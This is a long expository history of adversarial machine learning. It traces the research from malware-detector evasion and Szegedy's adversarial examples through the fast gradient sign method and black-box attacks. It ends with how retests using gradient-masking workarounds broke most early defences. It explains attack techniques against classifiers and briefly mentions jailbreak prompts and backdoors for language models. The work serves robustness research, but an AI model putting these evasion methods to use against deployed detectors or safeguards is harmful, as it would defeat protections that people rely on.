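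The RBF classifier was harder to evade, and the neural network, which had one hidden layer, appeared much more robust than either SVM. Most of the network's advantage came from its flat score. Adding the mimicry term made the attack more successful against the RBF classifier and far more successful against the network. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits these experiments with the first evidence that attackers could evade nonlinear malware detectors. The experiments don't directly overturn the 0.025% figure, because Šrndić and Laskov's detector used different features and far more data. But in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov themselves used the gradient attack to evade nonlinear PDF detectors.

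The detectors were hardly safer when attackers knew little about them. Attacks computed on surrogate models trained on just 100 files were only slightly less successful than those computed with full knowledge of the target.

Biggio and colleagues also gave what they called a toy example. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3s from 7s, then changed a 3 until the SVM took it for a 7. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Spread evenly, the change would be about 6 levels per pixel, well below the 15 to 17 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on average to fool their networks.

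In hindsight, the altered digit therefore looks like an adversarial example in the 2013 sense, or close to one. Biggio and colleagues noted that the final image only weakly resembled a 7, but that the SVM reliably misclassified it. They also showed that the mimicry term produced a more convincing mixture of 3 and 7. They didn't comment on how little the image had changed from the original 3. They used the picture to illustrate how the algorithm worked, and considered the malware result the important one.

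The classifier in the digit experiment was linear, and the original paper's nonlinear results were all on PDF files. Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, which does not match the original paper.

### Who was first

Biggio and Roli complain that a growing number of papers wrongly date the start of research on adversarial machine learning to 2014. They trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mention an earlier study in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material. By 2013, researchers had held a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and established their own annual workshop. Biggio and Roli also list ideas that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered,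 including surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks that keep the altered input within a fixed distance of the original.

They are plainly right about the history of the field, but the priority dispute over the discovery itself is harder to settle. In a 2022 slide presentation, *AI Security and Safety*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues from the same laboratory say that their group was the first to discover the impact of gradient-based attacks, "one year before adversarial examples". The year comes from comparing conference dates. Both papers were public by the end of 2013, so the real gap is months.

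Most likely, Szegedy found the effect first, Biggio published first, and neither knew of the other's work. Goodfellow acknowledges that Biggio's paper came out first but describes the two papers as concurrent work, and a 2012 e-mail he received from Bengio shows that Szegedy had already found the effect by then. Biggio and Roli say that their idea came from reading Šrndić and Laskov's paper, which was published in 2013. But Biggio had visited Laskov's university in 2011 and may have read a draft, so the publication date doesn't tell us exactly when he had the idea.

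They also disagree about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing that adversarial examples made for one model fool another. Biggio and Roli credit their own surrogate experiments, and the details of those experiments support them. The surrogates trained on files from the test set, which the target had never trained on, and the attacks worked about equally well when the surrogates used the files' true labels instead of the labels the target assigned. So transfer between classifiers with separate training data was in print before Szegedy's paper appeared. But each surrogate was deliberately the same type of classifier as its target. Szegedy and colleagues also showed transfer between networks of different sizes, between linear classifiers and networks, and between networks that differed in both design and training data.

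The larger contribution of "Intriguing properties of neural networks" was to show how small the changes to an input could be and which systems they could fool. Biggio's targets took about 100 keyword counts or 784 pixels as input and had at most one hidden layer. AlexNet was far larger and one of the best image classifiers in existence. Someone who knew the spam research could have predicted that an opponent could fool AlexNet, but would have had no reason to expect that the altered photograph would look the same as the original, or that the search would succeed on every photograph the researchers tried.

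### Why the security researchers did not predict it

The kind of features the security researchers' classifiers used explains this better than the number of features. The PDF detector had few, but Lowd and Meek's spam filters had almost 290,000, nearly twice as many as AlexNet has inputs. A word is either in a message or not, and the same is true of a keyword in a PDF file, so the smallest possible change is one whole word. Text therefore doesn't allow thousands of changes that are each too small to notice but have an effect together. Pixels do, but the security researchers seldom worked with them.

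Early research on evading spam filters and malware detectors measured an attack's size in ways that favoured a few large changes over many small ones. Dalvi and colleagues penalised the spammer for each altered feature, Lowd and Meek penalised the attacker in proportion to the total amount of change, and Biggio and colleagues limited that total. Suppose a linear score has weights 3, 2 and 1, and an attacker wants to lower it by 6. The smallest total change is to lower the first feature by 2 and leave the others alone. If the attacker minimises the L2 norm instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did, the best changes are 1.29, 0.86 and 0.43. The total is higher, 2.57 instead of 2, but the largest single change is smaller. In an image of 150,000 pixels, minimising the total tends to produce a few conspicuous dots, while minimising the L2 norm tends to produce a faint pattern across the whole image.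 The earlier measures made sense for spam, where every extra word makes the message longer.

Invisibility also meant something different for malware than for images. A comment inserted into a PDF file does not appear on the page, so the reader notices nothing. Nobody found this remarkable, because the detector examines parts of the file that the reader never sees. With an image, the network receives the same pixels as the viewer, so one would expect a change that matters to the network to be visible to the viewer as well. The security researchers were used to attacks that people couldn't detect, and had no reason to think of them as a puzzle about what classifiers learn.

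Security researchers also looked for threats where someone had a motive to attack. In Dalvi's game the adversary can alter only malicious messages, and Biggio's attacks all start from a malicious sample. No one stood to gain from making a classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich. This only partly explains why the researchers neglected photographs of everyday objects, because Globerson and Roweis's method also applies to failing sensors, where there is no attacker, and real attackers had already been altering images. From about 2005 spammers put their text into pictures to get around word filters, and when the filters began to read the pictures, spammers covered them with random noise. But the noise was easy to see, and the spammers hadn't computed it from the gradient of any classifier.

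The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safe probably did more to keep researchers from predicting adversarial examples in deep networks. If only linear filters were vulnerable, there was no reason to expect the same weakness in deep networks, which are highly nonlinear overall. Biggio and colleagues disproved the general belief only a few months before Szegedy's paper, and even in their results, neural networks seemed less vulnerable than SVMs until they added the mimicry term. The belief can't explain why image researchers were surprised, though, because most of them had never considered the question.

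Biggio and colleagues also expected the danger to lie in regions where training data is scarce, so that the classifier's answers there are more or less arbitrary. Their 2013 paper calls these regions "blind spots". An attacker reaches one by moving away from the known malicious samples, and as a remedy the paper proposes a boundary that encloses the legitimate samples more tightly. Szegedy and colleagues used the same phrase in their own 2013 paper, but they found their blind spots right beside ordinary photographs. The two descriptions are compatible, since an image can be very close to a photograph in pixel values and still be one that no camera would produce. But a researcher who thinks of blind spots as remote regions has little reason to search close to a well-classified example.

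Goodfellow's explanation for why nobody found adversarial examples sooner is that, before about 2013, image classifiers made too many ordinary mistakes for one more to stand out. This is plausible for photographs, but it fails for handwritten digits, which the best systems already read almost perfectly and on which anyone could have run Szegedy's search. Biggio and colleagues did run a similar search on digits, but treated the result as an illustration. Goodfellow's point better explains why people paid attention to Szegedy's paper than why nobody had found the effect earlier.

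The most important of these reasons seems to be how researchers measured cost. This determined which changes they would find, even when they had gradients, digit images and an interest in the worst case.

### Two literatures that did not meet

Szegedy and colleagues cite thirteen works on neural networks, computer vision, word vectors and ways of explaining classifiers, but none on adversarial machine learning. Biggio and colleagues, in turn, cite 26 works, mostly on security and SVMs, and the only one about recognising images is a 1995 comparison of methods for reading digits. The year before, AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest and appeared at NIPS, the conference that had hosted the security researchers' workshop in 2007.

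The separation affected how each group presented its result. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that deep networks violate a smoothness assumption "that underlies many kernel methods", which could lead readers to think that kernel methods were safe. But Biggio's experiments had just shown that attackers could also evade a classifier that used the RBF kernel, one of the most common kernels.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Cosma Shalizi asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers, especially those that use kernels, and suggested that "someone should try this for a support vector machine". He apparently did not know that Biggio and colleagues had attacked SVMs the year before, testing a linear SVM on digits and both linear and RBF SVMs on PDF files. But they had not tried the combination that would have answered his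 question, an SVM with a nonlinear kernel and changes to an image too small to see.

By 2018 the two groups were in contact. In their history, Biggio and Roli thank Goodfellow for commenting on the timeline, which shows the security research and the work on deep networks side by side, with dashed lines connecting related findings.

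## A cheap attack and a simple explanation: how a research field formed

In December 2014, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. In their view, deep networks fail for much the same reason as linear spam filters, except that an image allows thousands of tiny changes instead of a few large ones. This explanation led directly to an attack that needs only one gradient, so studying adversarial examples took much less computation.

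### How small changes add up

A linear classifier's score is w · x + b. A perturbation r changes it by

w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. The term for pixel i can then be at most ε|wᵢ|. It reaches that value when the pixel rises by ε if its weight is positive, or falls by ε if its weight is negative. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore r = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. It shifts the score by

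ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

and the opposite perturbation lowers the score by the same amount. The two-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights 2 and −3, gives the image (0.6, 0.4) a score of 0.2. With ε = 0.04, the score can fall by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which brings the image exactly to the boundary.

If the weights have an average absolute value of m, the shift is εmn, where n is the number of pixel values. The shift grows with n even though each pixel value still changes by only ε. The table shows the shift when every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps). The last column gives the typical shift when each pixel value goes up or down by ε at random.

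| Image | Pixel values | Largest shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Photograph, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 150.5 | 0.39 |

If the classifier scores the right class 5 points above any other, no perturbation of this size can change its answer on the digit, but one a thirtieth as large can change its answer on the photograph. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of image size, since a classifier for large images could have smaller weights. But smaller weights would weaken the worst perturbation and a typical random one equally, so the worst here would still be √n times as strong, or 28 times for the digit and 388 times for the photograph.

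Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why this sensitivity is a fault. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per pixel and discards anything finer, so changes too small for the file to record shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But they do affect a linear classifier's output if they all line up with its weights. The researchers called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking pictures.

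### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers keep them close to it because such networks are easier to train. The function max(0, z) is a straight line on either side of zero, and researchers tune sigmoid units to stay mostly on the steep, nearly straight part of their curve. Near a given image x, the loss J is approximately

J(x + r) ≈ J(x) + r · ∇J(x),

where ∇J(x) is the input gradient. This has the same form as the linear score, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the perturbation that raises the loss most is approximately

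r = ε sign(∇J(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It runs the image through the network, computes the input gradient in a single backward pass, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many such passes for each value of its constant c, and it had to try several values of c for each image.

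The single step worked on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks in the table consist of maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, so they are also made of straight pieces. The RBF network is the exception, because its units respond only to inputs near a stored point.

| Classifier | Images and ε | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
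|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The changes to the digits were large by the standards of 2013. An ε of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps. In slides for a 2016 lecture, Goodfellow gives the usual L2 length of such a perturbation as 7, about four times what Szegedy's search had needed. The 2014 paper defends the choice by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. So for digits, the paper had already dropped the requirement that a person should hardly notice the change.

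For ImageNet, the paper shows only one example, which became the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, the network that won several categories of the 2014 ImageNet contest, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with about 60% confidence. After a step of ε = 0.007, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99% confidence. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the data-science site KDnuggets, Goodfellow adds that the change is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the image used for publication. The two published panda images are therefore identical, and an attacker limited to ordinary image files could not have used this perturbation.

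The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues found the single-step method produced an error rate of 63 to 69% on ImageNet for ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. It therefore failed on about a third of photographs, even with a much larger ε, whereas Szegedy's slow search had succeeded on every image the team tried.

### How well the results support the explanation

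The method is derived from a linear approximation, so its frequent success is evidence that networks behave roughly linearly near real images. Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. If separately trained networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data, they should share its weaknesses and even make the same wrong choices. To test this, the team made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The team acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

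The RBF results support the paper's explanation less than they seem to. The paper lists RBF networks as resistant, but the one it tested still misclassified more than half the altered digits, although with very low confidence. A single step along a straight line is also a poor attack on a strongly curved function. Šrndić and Laskov had made a similar mistake with their malware detector. Researchers have since proposed several rival explanations of adversarial examples, some concerning the features that networks learn.

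### Training on one-step examples

Only a network with hidden layers can learn to resist these perturbations, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, because a linear classifier can't keep its score constant around each training image and still give different images different scores. Ordinary training doesn't ask a network to do this, so they changed the quantity it minimises to

½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇J(x))).

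At every training step, the procedure makes new adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trains the network on them along with the ordinary images. With the new method, this roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86 and 90%, so the direction of the perturbations made the difference. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. These error rates were measured with the one-step attack, and later attacks that used more computation broke networks trained this way.

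Accuracy on ordinary digits improved too, and the paper emphasised this result. The error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, only ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits. With a larger network, the error averaged 0.782% over five training runs. This was the best result then reported for networks that don't use the arrangement of the pixels, though it was statistically indistinguishable from the previous best of 0.79%. In the KDnuggets article, Goodfellow gave this gain as one reason why adversarial examples matter even if nobody is attacking. But in the 2018 lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he noted that the strongest defences by then usually reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

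### An attack that runs on a laptop

The new method also made it easier for outsiders to take part. The online programming journal Codewords published an account by a programmer who worked in machine learning but knew almost nothing about neural networks. After reading the 2014 paper, the programmer downloaded a trained copy of GoogLeNet and wrote a few lines of code to compute its input gradient. Shifting the pixels of a panda image by the sign of that gradient made the network label it a weasel. Repeating the shift in small steps made the network label it a vulture. The code ran on a three-year-old laptop without a graphics processor.

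The hardest part was installing Caffe, the free software that supplied the trained network, which took six hours. This suggests that downloadable trained networks, as well as the method, made the research more accessible. Anyone who could compute a gradient could repeat the central experiment without first training a network on more than a million photographs.

Ready-made code reduced the work further. By October 2016, Goodfellow was advertising CleverHans, an open-source library of standard attacks. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes how to run the fast gradient sign method with a single function call.

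The method also gave researchers a common test. They could fix ε, run the attack and report one error rate, which others could try to beat.

### Unrecognisable images and the "deep flaws" debate

The same month, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) fooled a network in a different way. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* presented images that look to people like static or abstract patterns, but that a network labels with near certainty as a lion or a starfish. These fooling images were not made by altering a photograph, so they are not adversarial examples in the 2013 sense.

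The team used evolutionary algorithms, which change images at random and keep the ones that score best. The version they chose kept the best image so far for every class at once:

1. Start with a collection of images.
2. Pick one, change it at random, and run it through the network.
3. If it scores higher than the current best image for any class, put it in that image's place.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

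In some runs, each pixel changed separately. In others, a small formula set each pixel's value based on its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. On MNIST, both kinds of run soon reached 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool by changing pixels separately. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The formula-based images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

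People on a website called Picbreeder had used the same kind of formula to breed images, choosing the pictures they liked, and had produced some that both they and AlexNet could recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable images too and, like Szegedy, got a result they hadn't hoped for. They write that they "did not set out to produce unrecognizable images". Some of their images did contain fragments of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. Evolution needed only features that set a class apart from the others, so it could leave out the rest of the ball.

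They also repeated the class visualisation that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman had published in 2013. They followed the gradient from a nearly uniform image and obtained mostly unrecognisable pictures that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. The 2013 paper hadn't reported its network's confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that evolution was unnecessary. They fed random noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. A linear classifier did so in 59.8% of cases, and an RBF network never did. They argued that a linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a network can be most confident about images unlike any it was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues offered a similar explanation and cited theirs. But fooling a network into giving any answer with 50% confidence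 is much easier than reaching 99% for a chosen class out of 1,000, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that evolution may be needed on ImageNet.

By 2015 the findings had started a public argument over deep learning's "deep flaws". Zachary Lipton defended the field on KDnuggets in an article titled "(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws", and Yoshua Bengio and Goodfellow joined in the comments. The site's editor then asked Goodfellow to expand his comments into an article, which he wrote as a list of myths and facts. He reported that he and his colleagues had fooled every kind of model they tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives an image the label of the most similar training example. Deep networks were therefore no worse than the alternatives, and with adversarial training they were the most resistant models he had studied.

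Goodfellow also argued that human brains don't share the weakness. Perturbations transfer between models, so if brains worked the same way, the altered images would be optical illusions for people too. This assumes that perturbations would also transfer from models to brains, and later experiments suggested that they can fool people who have very little time to look.

### Hosted models and printed photographs

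Until 2016, an attacker needed to know either the model or its training data. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2016) described an attack on a remotely hosted network in which the attacker sees only the label the network assigns to each input. The attacker generates artificial inputs, sends them to the target, and trains a local substitute on the labels it returns. The attacker then crafts adversarial examples against the substitute and uses them on the target, as Biggio and colleagues had done with surrogates trained on real files of the same kind as the target's.

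Papernot's team attacked a deep network hosted by the company MetaMind, then models hosted by Amazon and Google. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), showed that the substitute need not be the same type of model as the target. The demonstrations were less alarming than they sounded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that customers train the Google service on their own data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made image recogniser itself.

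An attacker who can't query the target can look for perturbations that fool several substitutes at once. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow reproduces in the 2018 lecture, images were designed to fool four ImageNet networks, and a fifth network classified only 0 to 6% of them correctly. The average distortion was about 17 brightness steps, ten times what Szegedy's search had needed with full access to AlexNet, so attacking an unknown model evidently required more visible changes.

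All these attacks fed digital images directly to the classifier. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues, including Goodfellow, printed adversarial images and photographed them with a mobile phone. A large fraction still fooled the ImageNet classifier they were made for, even though the researchers had not adjusted the images for the camera.

Later results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the equipment and the size of the change. When *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with the change limited to at most 2 to 16 brightness steps, printing could erase the perturbations made by standard digital attacks. Perturbations survived much better when the attack took account of how the network classified the printed version, and in many cases the network then misclassified every image.

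### Counting the papers

The literature stayed small for a while after the fast method appeared. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts papers cited in surveys of AI security and finds few on attacks or defences until about 2015. From 2016, attack papers outnumbered defence papers, and the gap was largest in 2021. The rise coincides with the attacks on hosted models and printed photographs, but it may equally reflect the time people needed to adopt the method.

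The most widely used count of papers on adversarial examples is a list kept by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, refers to more than 1,000 papers. The list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages* from Waseda University, which has continued the list. By 1 September 2026, Waseda had added another 2,806, including 226 from August.

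These figures cover far more than altered photographs. A program trained on Carlini's list selects the new entries, which include work on backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and on prompts that get language models to ignore their safety training. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) used a language model to pick out only papers on defending against adversarial examples and found 1,652 candidates.

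In 2024, ICLR honoured the discovery of adversarial examples by naming "Intriguing properties of neural networks" the runner-up for its Test of Time award. Most of the papers that followed the discovery, though, used the kind of test that "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" had introduced in 2014.

### The dispute over small perturbations

By 2018 researchers were disputing that test. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed the literature on defences and found well over fifty papers that used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, and wins if the classifier gets the result wrong. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system in which an attacker would have to keep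 the altered image indistinguishable from the original.

Real attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture. A spammer makes an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which is easier than computing a perturbation and works from every angle. Even when stealth helps, the attacker can usually choose which image to start from.

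Even a change that is hard to see may exceed the size limit set for attacks. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, for example, is a large change under any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit clearly readable, the defended network misclassified every image. Drawing random lines across the digit usually caused an error too, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

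They also proposed a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Against a classifier with a 5% error rate, this takes about 20 tries on average. Many defences increased the error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

Goodfellow was a co-author of the critique but disagreed with parts of it, and the paper records his objections. He thought that the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. The fast gradient sign method yields a single perturbation for each image, a vanishingly small part of everything the attacker could try, yet that one perturbation usually works on an undefended network. A designer should therefore estimate how often attacks will occur. If they make up a fraction p of all inputs, the expected error is

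(1 − p) × (error on ordinary images) + p × (error under attack).

In one ImageNet comparison, a defended network beat an undefended one only if p was at least 7.1%. A stronger attack would raise that threshold.

On the main point, Goodfellow largely agreed with the critics. In the 2018 lecture he called the small-norm problem a "toy game" and the "drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He described it as a way to test classifiers on images outside the dataset without paying people to label them, not as a current, applied security problem. If a change is small enough, the altered image keeps its original label, so a computer can check the classifier's answer. For such tests, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, and whether people notice the change is irrelevant.

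This fits the 2014 paper, which discusses what classifiers fail to understand and hardly mentions attackers. But Goodfellow had also encouraged the security interpretation with his 2016 lecture, which has slides on "practical attacks" and on hypothetical attacks on autonomous vehicles. Other researchers understandably took the toy problem as a model of real threats.

Geneticists study fruit flies because much of what they learn applies to other animals. Goodfellow similarly hoped that a simple method would solve the toy problem and also work on images that nobody could label automatically. By his own account, the outcome was disappointing. The best defences were trained directly on the measure used to test them, and they protected only against the kind of perturbation used in training. The critics were therefore right about security, and the case for the toy problem as basic research rests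 more on what researchers learned about networks than on the defences they developed.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved, and that researchers who study attacks on language models now face problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The test for small perturbations, by contrast, had an agreed size limit and a score that other researchers could check. Most of the early defences failed when they were checked.

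## Why most early defences failed when retested

By 2017 researchers had tried many ways to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, with little success. Some had turned to detecting and rejecting these images instead, which seemed easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested ten detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them. Most of the detectors had appeared effective because their designers tested them against attackers who didn't know a detector was there.

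One of the ten defences trained a digit classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial". It caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits that Carlini and Wagner had made for the undefended network. They then aimed the same attack at the defended network, searching for images that it would assign to a chosen digit class rather than the eleventh. The attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in L2 length. Another defence blurred each image, by averaging each patch of 3 by 3 pixels, before classifying it. This undid 80% of the adversarial digits when the attacker was unaware of the blur. But the blur is equivalent to an extra convolutional layer, and when Carlini and Wagner included that layer in the network they attacked, they needed no larger perturbations than before.

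The detector that resisted attack longest switched off random units and measured how much the network's answers varied between runs. It still caught 60% of the images produced by the first attack designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack had failed because it measured variation using the network's probabilities. These can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant could balance the measure against the size of the perturbation. They rewrote the attack to use the scores before softmax and to fool many copies of the network at once, each with different random units switched off. It then worked 98% of the time. The perturbations were nearly visible on digits. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, they were five times as large as before but still invisible.

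### A flat score and an unmoved boundary

A defence can also block an attack by accident, by removing the gradient that the attack uses. Suppose the two-pixel classifier, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.2, now rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before scoring the image. The image (0.6, 0.4) still scores 0.2, so it is still an A. But rounding removes any very small change to either pixel, so the input gradient is exactly zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore leaves the image unchanged, and a gradient-based search has no direction to move in. In tests that used only these attacks, the classifier would appear perfectly robust.

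But raising the second pixel from 0.4 to 0.451 makes it round to 0.5. The score falls to −0.1 and the answer becomes B. This change has a length of 0.051, slightly less than the 0.0555 needed to fool the classifier without rounding.

Goodfellow calls the effect gradient masking. The defence removes the useful gradient but does not make the decision boundary secure. The usual sign is that adversarial examples made for another model still work. Biggio's group had encountered a naturally occurring version of the problem in 2013, when a neural network's flat score made it seem much harder to evade than it was.

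Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable, and found ways around three forms of it. The first is the one in the example, where some step such as rounding has no usable gradient. Such a step g usually leaves the image almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the image through the whole defended network as usual, but computes the gradient as if g were absent:

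∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

In the two-pixel case, this gives the old gradient of the score, (2, −3). Small steps in the opposite direction, (−2, 3), move the image to (0.566, 0.451), which rounds to (0.6, 0.5), and the classifier labels it B. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps than usual.

The second form comes from randomness. If the defence resizes the image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one resizing may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead follow the average gradient over many random resizings. In the third form, the defence runs the image through a long loop of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or explodes as it is computed back through the loop. The attacker can avoid computing that gradient by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

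### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defences at ICLR 2018. Nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. They attacked all nine defences within the limits stated in each paper and published the results in February, before the conference. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or 8 brightness steps, except in the last row, where the limit was half that.

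| Defence | Images | Accuracy when retested |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detecting adversarial images by their distance from neighbouring ones | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from patches of other images | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switching off random units | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
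| Replacing the image with a more probable one close by | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replacing the image with one that an image generator can produce | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with a multi-step attack | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Adversarial training with examples from a second network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues consider six of them completely broken and the seventh, which used the image generator, partly broken. They had found digits that the generator could produce and that the network misclassified, so a perfect version of the defence would have let them through. The real version reproduced its inputs imprecisely, which made more than half of the attacks fail. Only the two forms of adversarial training performed about as well as originally reported.

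Goodfellow co-designed the first defence in the table, which was meant to break up the near-linearity that he blamed for adversarial examples. It turned a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, with a 1 for each tenth that the value exceeds. This step has no gradient, so its designers built a special attack to test it. They reported 50% accuracy, or 80% when the defence was combined with adversarial training. In the retest, the new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combination was weaker than adversarial training alone, presumably because the attack used in training was too weak.

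Most of the designers had considered strong attacks, and several had explained why such attacks wouldn't work. The paper on random resizing called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over random draws made the attack possible and cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The paper on replacing an image with a more probable one had ruled out an attack on the whole system because the gradient would vanish and the computation would take too long. Another team had tested its randomised network with an attack that took a single gradient step. Each paper had measured how hard the network was to attack with the tools available to its designers.

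### Testing by an attacker who knows the defence

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect a hidden gradient:

- a single-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- examples made for another network do better than a direct attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none;
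- a larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

None of these should happen if the attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so the attack should always succeed. The first defence in the table showed the second sign in its own paper. Examples made for another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which used far more information, reduced it only to 80%.

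Researchers soon began using the list as a checklist, treating a defence that showed none of the five signs as free of gradient obfuscation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this trend. Any of the signs is good evidence that a test was too weak, but Athalye and colleagues had themselves written that the list might not cover every case, so the absence of signs proves very little.

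They recommend an adaptive attack instead. The designers first fix every detail of the defence, and then someone who knows those details tries to break it. If the designers change the defence in response, the attack has to start again. In the detector papers, by contrast, the attack came first and the designers built the defence to meet it. According to Goodfellow, a defender who moves second usually wins simply by training on the attacks, and the result is little more interesting than ordinary training on distorted images. Moving first is harder, and he considers this the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

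A defence fails if even one attack works, so its designers have to show that none does. Averaging the results of each attack separately can hide a weakness. Suppose one attack fools a network on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. Researchers would report 50% accuracy against each attack, but an attacker who tried both on every image would reduce it to zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore want researchers to count an image as safe only if every attack on it has failed. They also reject limits on computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

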